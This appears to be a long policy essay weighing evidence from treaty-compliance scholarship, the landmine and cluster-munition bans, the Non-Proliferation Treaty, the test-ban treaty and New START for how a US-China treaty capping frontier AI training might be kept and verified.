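Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American scholars of international law, argued in the 1990s that states rarely break treaties on purpose. In their view, most violations happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the staff or money to comply, or circumstances have changed. They recommended clarifying the rule, giving technical help and making every state's conduct visible. They thought punishment was usually costly and could wreck the cooperation it was meant to protect.

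Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt the explanation. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She finds about as many mistakes at fifteen of their concerts as at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier music. Similarly, governments find it easy to comply when they negotiate treaties that require little of them.

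Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If either cheats, the other can retaliate by raising its tariffs again. A threat to retaliate for two rounds is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts require threats of longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat never to cooperate again deters cheating only on cuts of up to about 37 percent. The exact figure depends on their assumptions, but it is hard to avoid their general conclusion that a treaty that demands more needs stronger enforcement.

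The two theories make different predictions about a demanding AI limit, such as MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations on training. On the Chayes view, the United States and China would mostly keep to the cap once they had agreed to it. Breaches would be failures such as missed deadlines for registering chips, or a laboratory's honest mistake about which computation counts. The parties would need a good technical body and a reliable way to ask each other questions. On the view of Downs and colleagues, a cap far below what companies already use would be a very deep treaty, and the temptation to cheat would grow as a rival seemed closer to superintelligence. Compliance with earlier, easier treaties would therefore be weak evidence that this one would hold.

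An AI treaty might be even harder to enforce than the tariff agreement in their example. A country that cheats on tariffs gains for a while and then suffers retaliation. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might not fear retaliation, so the other side would have to detect and stop the project before it succeeded. But if both governments believed that nobody could control such a system, neither would expect to gain by building it secretly, and the Chayes prescription might be enough. Leaders' beliefs therefore matter a great deal. Treasury Secretary Bessent's case for staying ahead of China, for example, assumes that someone can win the race.

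An audit treaty is a less demanding test of compliance. Several companies already face reporting duties in California and the EU, and two have promised to admit permanent outside evaluators. Both theories would predict good compliance with a treaty that required roughly the same measures, though Downs and colleagues would add that the treaty had changed little.

### How a treaty works at home

In Simmons's account, a treaty can change what a government does by putting an issue on the national agenda, giving people a legal argument to use in court, or helping campaigners organise. These effects don't depend much on foreign governments punishing violators. Each would work differently in the United States, China and a middle-sized democracy such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

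In the Netherlands, signing an AI treaty would probably lead parliament to debate whether to approve it and what laws it required. An American president can choose not to send a treaty to the Senate, and the Senate can choose not to act on one it receives. In 2022, the Council on Foreign Relations listed ten treaties that the United States had not ratified. President Carter signed the convention on discrimination against women in 1980, and the full Senate has still never voted on it. In China, the Communist Party's leaders set the agenda, so a treaty is more likely to reflect their priorities than to change them. It could still help officials who already want stricter safety rules persuade others in the government.

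Dutch courts have been willing to enforce international commitments against their own government. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to uphold an order that the government cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The campaign group Urgenda had won the order. A Dutch group could bring a similar case if the government licensed exports that an AI treaty forbade. American campaigners would generally need an act of Congress before they could use an AI treaty against a company, as the Medellín case shows. Chinese campaigners could not expect a court to rule against the Party on a matter of national strategy.

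Governments can use treaties in court as well. The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets before an international tribunal, and Uruguay won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty as paramount in defending the rules. A smaller country that closed a foreign AI company's data centre might face a similar claim, and would have a stronger defence if a treaty required the closure.

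Mobilisation looks most promising in the United States, because it has free campaign groups and many of the developers' employees already want international cooperation. A treaty would give them a specific demand, ratification. It would also give the companies something specific to oppose, and they have far more money than the opponents of human rights victims usually spend on such fights. Simmons found that human rights treaties had weaker effects in stable democracies because their laws already protected most of the rights in question. That reason doesn't apply to AI, since no American law caps training. Dutch campaigners are just as free, but their country has no leading frontier developer, so they would have to concentrate on ASML and on the Dutch government's positions in the EU. In China, independent campaigning on such a subject would be dangerous, so pressure would have to come from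 scientists and officials whom the Party trusts.

International rules can be forgotten if they lack organised supporters. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the effects of a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, focusing on four rich countries. Eleven months after governments adopted the code, and again after four years, most interviewees said it had not significantly changed policy or regulation. One explanation the paper considers is that such agreements need strong coalitions to push for them, as well as incentives and institutions.

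Even successful campaigning may not produce the result campaigners want. The tobacco treaty had energetic supporters, and many governments passed laws to carry it out. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared global cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted the treaty in 2003, and found no evidence that consumption fell faster afterwards. It fell more than expected in rich countries and rose in poorer ones. An AI treaty could have a similar result if AI training fell in countries with active campaigners and grew elsewhere.

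### From many states to a few

Most of this evidence comes from treaties with dozens of members, whereas a frontier AI treaty would depend on two countries. The 2022 synthesis excluded two-country treaties, so it provides no direct evidence about a deal between the United States and China. Among the treaties it did cover, Poirier told Nautilus, those with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better, perhaps because the members were more committed, already thought alike or held each other accountable. The United States and China could watch each other closely, but they think alike on few issues.

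Matching, which compares countries that joined a treaty with similar countries that did not, would be almost useless for studying a frontier AI treaty. Simmons and Hopkins could not find a good match for about a third of the countries that accepted the currency rule, even though most of those were ordinary economies that resembled many others. Only China resembles the United States in AI, and it would probably join at the same time. Perhaps half a dozen companies do most of the work, so an average effect would not be meaningful either. One company's secret training run could defeat the treaty even if every other company obeyed it.

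Evidence from the currency rule may also overstate how durable an AI treaty would be, because a state cannot formally withdraw its acceptance of Article VIII. Other commitments are easier to undo. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* gives the example of Russia, which withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty without withdrawing its signature. Finke's AI agreement would let a party leave on four months' notice.

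The warning about selection applies to an AI treaty much better than any of the numbers do. If the United States and China sign a treaty after their companies have decided to slow down, compliance will look excellent from the first day. Anyone who wants to measure the treaty's effect should therefore record the companies' training plans and chip orders before negotiations begin. In the currency case, a baseline taken on the day of signing would have missed most of the change, which had started four years earlier.

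## What happened to weapons bans that the great powers refused?

The best evidence that a treaty can influence countries outside it comes from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws antipersonnel mines (those that explode when a person steps on or touches them). The United States, Russia and China never joined. Yet the United States hardly used them for more than thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War, and by 2010 almost every other government outside the treaty had stopped laying them too. If the treaty caused that restraint, an AI treaty might have some effect even if the major powers refused to join.

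### A ban without exceptions

By the mid-1990s, governments had discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum where the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons ran into trouble. They had agreed only to modest limits, because the states that used mines most opposed a ban and could block one. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada bypassed these states. In October 1996, Canada hosted 50 states in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the conference by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Small and middle powers negotiated it in partnership with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of activist groups, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

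The text could be strict because no reluctant state had a veto. A member may "never under any circumstances" use, make, stockpile or transfer an antipersonnel mine. It has four years to get rid of its stockpile and ten to clear its minefields, and it cannot join with reservations. The United States took part in the negotiations but refused to sign, arguing that the treaty would stop it using mines to defend South Korea. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas also stayed out. The sponsors had accepted this risk because they thought a strict ban without some states would protect more civilians than a weak one that every state could sign.

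The mine ban treaty now has 162 members. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The members achieved this without the United States, Russia or China, although some of them would probably have got rid of their mines anyway.

### How outsiders behaved

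The political scientist Adam Bower makes the fullest case, in *Norms without the great powers* (2015), that the treaty also changed the conduct of non-members. He argues that a treaty is part of a wider set of rules and expectations, and that a state that rejects the treaty still faces the rest of them. China and the United States refused the mine ban, but both say they support the older laws that protect civilians in war. Once most governments had decided that mines violate the purpose of those laws, a country that kept its mines had to explain why.

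In *Authority in the Breach*, a conference draft, Bower (2011) looks for the kinds of evidence that lawyers use to identify customary law: what states do, and whether they talk as if a rule binds them. Bower counts 17 governments that used antipersonnel mines between 1997 and 1999, all but one of them non-members of the mine ban treaty at the time. After 2007 only Russia and Myanmar still used them regularly, and by 2010 only Myanmar did. Wars continued during this period, with 32 armed conflicts involving states in 2007 alone, according to one dataset that Bower cites.

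Governments outside the treaty also changed how they talked about mines. Almost all of them accepted that mines were a humanitarian problem, and none voted against the annual UN resolution urging states to join the treaty. China told a meeting of members in 2003 that it applauded the treaty's objective. Georgia, which had not joined, denied accusations that it had laid mines around South Ossetia. Sri Lanka admitted using mines and said the war had forced it to. Bower reads the denials and excuses as signs of a norm, since a government that considered mines ordinary weapons would have had no reason to deny or excuse using them.

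This way of reading the evidence is generous to the norm, because it counts restraint, denials and excuses as support. Bower even suggests that unproven allegations of American mine use in Afghanistan might support the norm, because officials seemed to want to obscure what had happened. Only open and unapologetic use counts clearly against it, as when Russia said it laid mines to protect "facilities of high importance" in Chechnya and elsewhere. Statements are easy to make, so what states outside the treaty did with their mines deserves more weight.

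The American record is the most impressive. The United States never joined the treaty, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country made no new antipersonnel mines, used none except in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none that the treaty prohibits until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. But it kept the option of using mines. In 2022 an official put the American stockpile at about 3 million, according to *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

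American officials first justified keeping landmines by pointing to Korea. In 2004 the Bush administration also argued that the real danger to civilians came from "persistent" mines, which stay live for decades. It promised to stop using those anywhere after 2010 but kept mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The treaty bans both kinds. Bower points out that the administration had accepted the campaigners' concern for civilians and used it to defend the weapon.

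### Why refusal may have helped

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that great-power opposition can help a new norm take off. Scholars usually assume that a norm either has great powers behind it or has to overcome their opposition. By this account, governments in the early stages of the mine ban wanted to be seen as leaders, and campaigners praised them for it. They were not copying their peers or trying to escape public shame. Canada would have had much less opportunity to lead if the United States had written the treaty.

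This is a good explanation of why so many countries joined so fast, but it doesn't explain as well why a country that stayed out would change its behavior, since nobody was praising Russia.

Petrova's other case is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Norway again led the effort outside the consensus forum, and the United States, Russia and China again refused to join. Non-members have shown less restraint this time. Russia has used cluster munitions throughout its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine, also a non-member, has used them too, and the United States began supplying it with them in July 2023. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that cluster munitions caused at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, among the worst yearly figures so far.

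The two campaigns used similar methods against the same opponents. One difference is that modern armies still valued cluster munitions for hitting troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, while the richest armies had largely learned to do without antipersonnel mines. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a ban does more to restrain countries that haven't joined it when the weapon is less useful to them.

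### Would outsiders have stopped anyway?

The first difficulty for Bower's argument is that, as with the currency rule, much of the change came before the legal commitment. The United States last used mines on a large scale in 1991. The Quaker lobby group FCNL describes the American transfers of 2024 as ending a 32-year pause in exports, which puts the start of the pause in 1992. In 1996 President Clinton gave up persistent mines everywhere except Korea. Nobody signed the treaty until 1997, so it cannot have caused any of this.

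The campaign against mines might have caused some of the early American restraint, because activists were already organising in 1992. In that case the treaty and the restraint had a common cause. The treaty did affect later policy, because Presidents Obama and Biden both wanted to bring American practice into line with its text. In 2014 Obama forbade American forces to use antipersonnel mines, or help others break the treaty, anywhere outside Korea, and in 2022 Biden restored that policy after President Trump had cancelled it.

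A more serious rival explanation is that American forces seldom needed mines. They spent most of the period fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they moved constantly and mines would have endangered their own patrols. In Korea, where a large army might attack across a fixed border, the United States kept its mines throughout. American restraint therefore matched American needs rather closely. Between January 2020 and June 2022, when Trump's first policy allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere, they still had little reason to lay any.

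Usefulness explains less about why the other governments stopped. Mines are cheap, and China argued in 1999 that countries without advanced weapons still needed them for defence. Yet many poor countries joined the ban. If cost had been decisive, they would have kept their mines while rich countries bought substitutes. Bower's comparison with the number of wars also supports this point, though it would be stronger if it showed that mines would have been useful in the later wars.

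Allies also put pressure on the United States. Amnesty International USA noted that every other NATO country belonged to the treaty in 2020. Members may not help anyone do what the treaty forbids, so an American officer who laid mines during a joint operation could have put Canadian or British colleagues in legal trouble. This is one way a treaty can affect a country that hasn't joined, so it supports Bower. But alliances can also discourage a country from joining. A US official said in 2022 that if the United States joined, the same clause on assistance would prevent it from meeting its defence responsibilities to South Korea.

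### Armed groups that signed a pledge

Rebel groups cannot join treaties. Since 2000, the organisation Geneva Call has invited them to sign a "deed of commitment" that copies the mine ban treaty and lets monitors check their compliance. By the end of 2014, 50 groups in 10 countries had signed. The main rebel movement in southern Sudan signed in October 2001, and the Sudanese government joined the treaty two years later.

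Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, used these pledges to test whether those who sign already differ from those who don't, studying governments and armed groups in the countries where Geneva Call worked up to 2009. On a simple comparison, governments that had joined the treaty were less likely to use mines, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for armed groups' decisions to sign. The pledge seemed to restrain armed groups only after this correction. Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used mines, so a simple comparison probably understates any restraining effect of the pledge.

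The study also found direct signs of selection, since governments that had used mines were less likely to join the treaty and the Sudanese rebels had already stopped using mines when they signed. However, the data on mine use include improvised bombs set off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban, so a government that had given up every antipersonnel mine could still be counted as a user. The result is a reason to doubt that the treaty restrained governments fighting civil wars, but it does not settle the question, and it has no bearing on countries like the United States.

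### When the threat returned

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and has since laid mines there on an enormous scale. The other reversals followed.

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| November and December 2024 | The United States announces two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| June to August 2025 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland give notice that they will leave the treaty |
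| July 2025 | Ukraine declares that it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war |
| 2 December 2025 | The United States removes geographic limits on its use of mines |
| December 2025 | The three Baltic states leave the treaty; its other members reject Ukraine's suspension |
| January and February 2026 | Finland and then Poland leave |

Biden barred transfers of mines in 2022 and then made an exception for Ukraine. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the Ukrainians needed mines because Russia was sending soldiers ahead on foot to clear the way for its vehicles. The Trump administration went much further. A Pentagon memorandum (US Department of War, 2025) lets senior commanders authorise the use of mines and stops the destruction of those that still work. It describes mines as a way to help American forces hold off an enemy that outnumbers them.

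The only restriction the memorandum keeps is that American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and deactivate if that fails. The American government had chosen this rule for itself, having begun to give up persistent mines in 1996, before the treaty existed. The additional limits that Obama and Biden took from the treaty did not last.

The treaty's withdrawal rule, meant to keep members in during a war, probably affected the timing of the European withdrawals by giving governments that feared war a reason to leave before one started. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. Poland and its neighbours could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it claimed instead to have suspended the treaty under the general law of treaties. Responsible Statecraft's *What use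 is a mine ban treaty* reports that in 1997 negotiators rejected a proposal to allow suspension. Members affirmed at their December 2025 meeting that the treaty does not permit it.

These events could mean that the norm was always weak and nobody had tested it. Bower's 2011 draft unintentionally gives this view some support. It names Finland, Poland and Lebanon as hard cases because they had refrained from using mines to defend their borders despite having historically aggressive neighbours. Finland and Poland joined the treaty in 2012, and both have now left. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines.

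But fear of an attack does not fully explain the departures. Norway shares a border with Russia and remains a member, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory (Matúšů 2026, *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). The five departing countries also followed the legal procedure and gave public reasons, although they could have hidden mines and kept their membership. Responsible Statecraft blames the weak response to Lithuania's 2024 decision to leave the cluster munitions convention. Lithuania's allies hardly complained, and other governments learned that they could leave a treaty without much criticism.

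The norm therefore seems to have been real but conditional. It made mines embarrassing, which was enough to restrain governments that had only a moderate use for them, but not several that feared invasion. Russia, the country outside the treaty whose restraint would have mattered most to those governments, had never given up its right to use mines and resumed using them on a large scale when it went to war.

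Casualty figures are a poor measure of the norm's strength. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, according to figures in Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar's army and its opponents are still laying mines, but many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the war to land where explosives remained.

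### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI treaty without the United States or China would have to influence them the way the mine ban influenced countries outside it. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 12 mine producers outside the ban, a larger and more varied group than the leading AI developers.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stigma | Campaigners could show maimed civilians | The worst predicted harm has not happened, and many people like the products |
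| Visibility of a breach | Mines stay in the ground and injure people | Large data centres are visible, but the purpose of a training run is not |
| Military value | Moderate, with substitutes for rich armies | Possibly decisive |
| Producers | Many countries can make them | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

Superintelligence would be harder to stigmatize than mines were. The mine campaign asked governments to stop something already hurting people in dozens of countries, whereas the case against superintelligence rests mainly on a forecast. A serious accident could change this quickly. Until one happens, smaller governments may still want the credit for leading, as one would expect from Petrova's argument. Finland and Norway led the declaration of September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Finland had left the mine treaty eight months earlier, so its support for one norm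 did not guarantee that it would keep another when its own security was at stake.

Secrecy also weakens Bower's mechanism. A government that denies laying mines takes a risk because deminers may dig them up, although it is often hard to prove who laid them. Without inspectors who could see what its chips were doing, a government would take less of a risk in denying that it had trained a forbidden model. Its denial would then be easy to make and would be little evidence that the norm had any force.

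The difference in military value weakens the comparison with mines even more. The United States gave up mines where it could fight without them and kept them in Korea. Both major parties believe that AI matters a great deal to their power, so a frontier AI treaty would require them to give up something more like the mines in Korea than the mines the United States never used in Iraq. The threat that broke the norm against mines in eastern Europe took decades to return, whereas each government can already see a rival making progress in AI. If a norm on AI failed as superintelligence came within reach, it would fail when people most needed it.

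Because there are few frontier AI producers, a treaty would be easier to verify if they joined, but it would have little to restrict if they refused. The mine ban accomplished a great deal among its own members, who destroyed 55 million mines and had fields to clear. Most countries have no frontier training runs to stop. If the United States and China ignored an AI treaty, its members could still restrict sales of the chips or machinery that some of them control, but they would achieve nothing comparable to the destruction of those mines.

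A more modest possibility is that AI companies could make pledges like those armed groups make through Geneva Call. Neither can join a treaty, but a company in a country that had refused to join could promise to follow the treaty's safety rules and admit its inspectors, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. The comparison fails if the company's government objects, because a rebel group is already defying its government when it signs, whereas an American company would need the US government to tolerate foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

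## What happened to weapons treaties that the great powers led?

The United States and the Soviet Union led negotiations on the main nuclear treaties of the Cold War, and with Britain they sponsored the ban on biological weapons. Most campaigners want an AI treaty with the United States and China at its centre, so these treaties are a closer match than the mine ban, which had to work without the great powers. Their results varied widely, partly because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts other countries, while later treaties required the great powers to restrict themselves.

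### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was meant to prevent this. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, these members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament.

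Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although France and China waited until 1992. Finke says that members gave an international body unprecedented control, and that they agreed to this because they strongly feared nuclear war. But the five countries most able to start such a war did not accept the same inspections. They have also been slow to meet their commitment to work toward disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes more than 15 years without progress.

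A cap on AI training would reverse the arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States and China would have to accept the tightest limits while most other members would give up little. The treaty is therefore better evidence that powerful states can get other states to accept limits than that they will accept limits themselves.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors originally focused on the nuclear material that governments declared. They measured it, sealed containers and installed cameras to make sure that none went missing. They aimed to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. They rarely looked for undeclared material.

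Iraq took advantage of this. It had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

The IAEA responded quickly at first. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. The following year it used this power against North Korea, whose account of its plutonium did not match the inspectors' samples. A more permanent reform, the Additional Protocol, followed in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at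 the site, and can take swabs to detect traces of undeclared work.

The reform of IAEA inspections is the best evidence that an imperfect treaty can create institutions that later improve. The agency already had laboratories, trained inspectors and a board that could decide by majority vote, so a scandal led to a better system instead of a debate about whether to have one. But the reform, called the Additional Protocol, took six years, and each country could choose whether to accept it. About 140 have. Iran applied it during two periods but has since stopped, and Brazil and Argentina have never accepted it.

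Six years is a long time in AI. In late 2020, the leading language model was GPT-3. The powerful members of the IAEA's board also had little to lose from stricter inspections, because most would take place in other countries. On the council in the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be voting for stricter inspections of themselves.

The treaty's conferences have a poorer record. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without one, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* explains that the United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear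 sites. The IAEA kept operating through all three failures. An AI treaty would be safer if its inspectorate could adapt without waiting for a conference of all members.

### Did the treaty keep the number down?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be part of the reason, but governments that never wanted nuclear weapons also had good reason to join, and they probably would not have built them anyway.

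CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 earlier statistical studies. Six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The CSIS paper describes a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, as the most credible statistical answer so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate case and matched cases on factors that included the country's estimated likelihood of joining the treaty. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member.

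The main objection is that governments hide what they want. A leader who intends to build a bomb has good reason to look like one who doesn't, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different plans. Nuclear programmes are also secret, so researchers disagree about when some of them began, and there are so few that reclassifying a handful can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS takes this seriously but concludes that statistics may never settle the question.

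The treaty probably reduced the number of attempts, though perhaps by much less than these estimates suggest. It could have done so partly by binding later governments. A leader who regretted a predecessor's decision to join would have to expel the inspectors or deceive them, and expelling them would alert rivals. This would be useful in an AI treaty, because a less worried government might replace one that signed after a frightening accident.

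Other explanations are also strong. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. South Korea and Taiwan worked secretly towards a weapon while they belonged to the treaty in the 1970s, and both stopped mainly because the United States threatened to withdraw support they needed. Building a bomb was expensive and difficult, and it became harder after the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed on export controls in the 1970s. Sweden had given up its weapons programme by the time it joined, so the treaty does little to explain that decision.

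The treaty and these other influences sometimes worked together. When American officials confronted South Korea, they could accuse it of breaking a promise as well as displeasing an ally. But the more American power explains these outcomes, the less we can infer from the nuclear record about an AI treaty between rivals. The United States could influence South Korea by offering protection and threatening to withdraw it. The United States and China have no such leverage over each other.

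### The countries outside

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The main nuclear suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. From 1992, they generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear country unless it accepted inspections of all its nuclear facilities. They counted India as a non-nuclear country under this rule.

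In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause on nuclear tests. This brought more reactors under inspection, but India kept its bombs and gained most of the trade open to the treaty's members. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. A large country outside an AI treaty could hope for a deal like India's if members wanted its market or its support against a rival.

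North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and came under suspicion in 1992. In 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites, it announced that it would leave. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not stopped North Korea from building more bombs.

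CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. This is accurate but a little generous to the treaty, since North Korea had probably separated some of the plutonium it needed while it was still a member. A member can learn the technology, build the facilities and then leave. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring a member to give up its large chip clusters before leaving, but that member would still know how to train models.

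### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus the negotiating forum required. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. But the treaty still needs ratification by 44 specific states to enter into force, and nine of them have not ratified it.

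Nuclear testing has nevertheless almost stopped. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, but have conducted only about ten publicly confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Three countries that had not signed the treaty conducted all of them.

| Country | Last confirmed nuclear test | Position on the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
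| Russia | 1990, as the Soviet Union | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | May 1998 | Never signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Never signed |
| North Korea | September 2017 | Never signed |

The test-ban treaty did not cause all of this restraint, since Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before it existed. A ban also suited the United States because it already knew the most about nuclear weapons. It had tested more than a thousand times and could use its data and computers to maintain its weapons. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), specialists warn that renewed American testing would lead other countries to test as well and give them a chance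 to catch up.

China's case is better evidence of the treaty's influence. China had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests and had more to learn from further ones, yet it stopped testing as the talks were ending. India and Pakistan refused to sign, but each announced a moratorium after its tests in 1998 and has kept it. Both wanted relief from the resulting criticism and sanctions, so the norm against testing seems to have had some effect even on countries outside the treaty.

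France and China hurried to finish a last series of nuclear tests before the test ban was ready. Governments negotiating a cap on AI training should expect a similar rush, since a company could start its largest run while diplomats were still discussing the limit. A finished model would also be more useful to its owner than a completed bomb test, because the company could keep selling it.

The signatories of the test-ban treaty built its monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. More than 300 stations and laboratories now check for seismic waves, underwater and low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. An AI treaty could likewise create a technical body at signature to register chips and compare methods of testing models while parliaments debated ratification. Such a body would need money. The Brussels Times' *EU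 urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a shortage of funds threatens the test-ban monitoring system.

The network cannot reliably identify very small nuclear tests, as a recent dispute shows. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. Aaj TV's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 metric tons of TNT, and these events were much weaker. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), the United States says China muffled the explosion, but no other government had confirmed the claim when PISM wrote in mid-February. China called the accusation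 a pretext for American testing.

Inspectors could help settle the argument by visiting the site, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. An AI monitoring body set up before its treaty took effect would have the same weakness. It might notice an unexplained data centre from its power use but have no right to go inside.

The restraint on testing now looks less secure. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, and said it would not test unless the United States did. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the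 Department of Energy does the testing, and that some people thought he meant testing missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

The United States had announced no nuclear explosion by early December 2026. In September the NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned in August that even considering new nuclear tests was dangerous, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Thirty years of restraint have depended heavily on each major power believing that the others would not test, and an accusation that nobody can check weakens that belief even if it is false.

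### How New START came apart

New START, which took effect in 2011, is the closest precedent for rival powers inspecting each other's most sensitive sites. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and they also exchanged data and notified each other when they moved weapons.

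Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty's limits did. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

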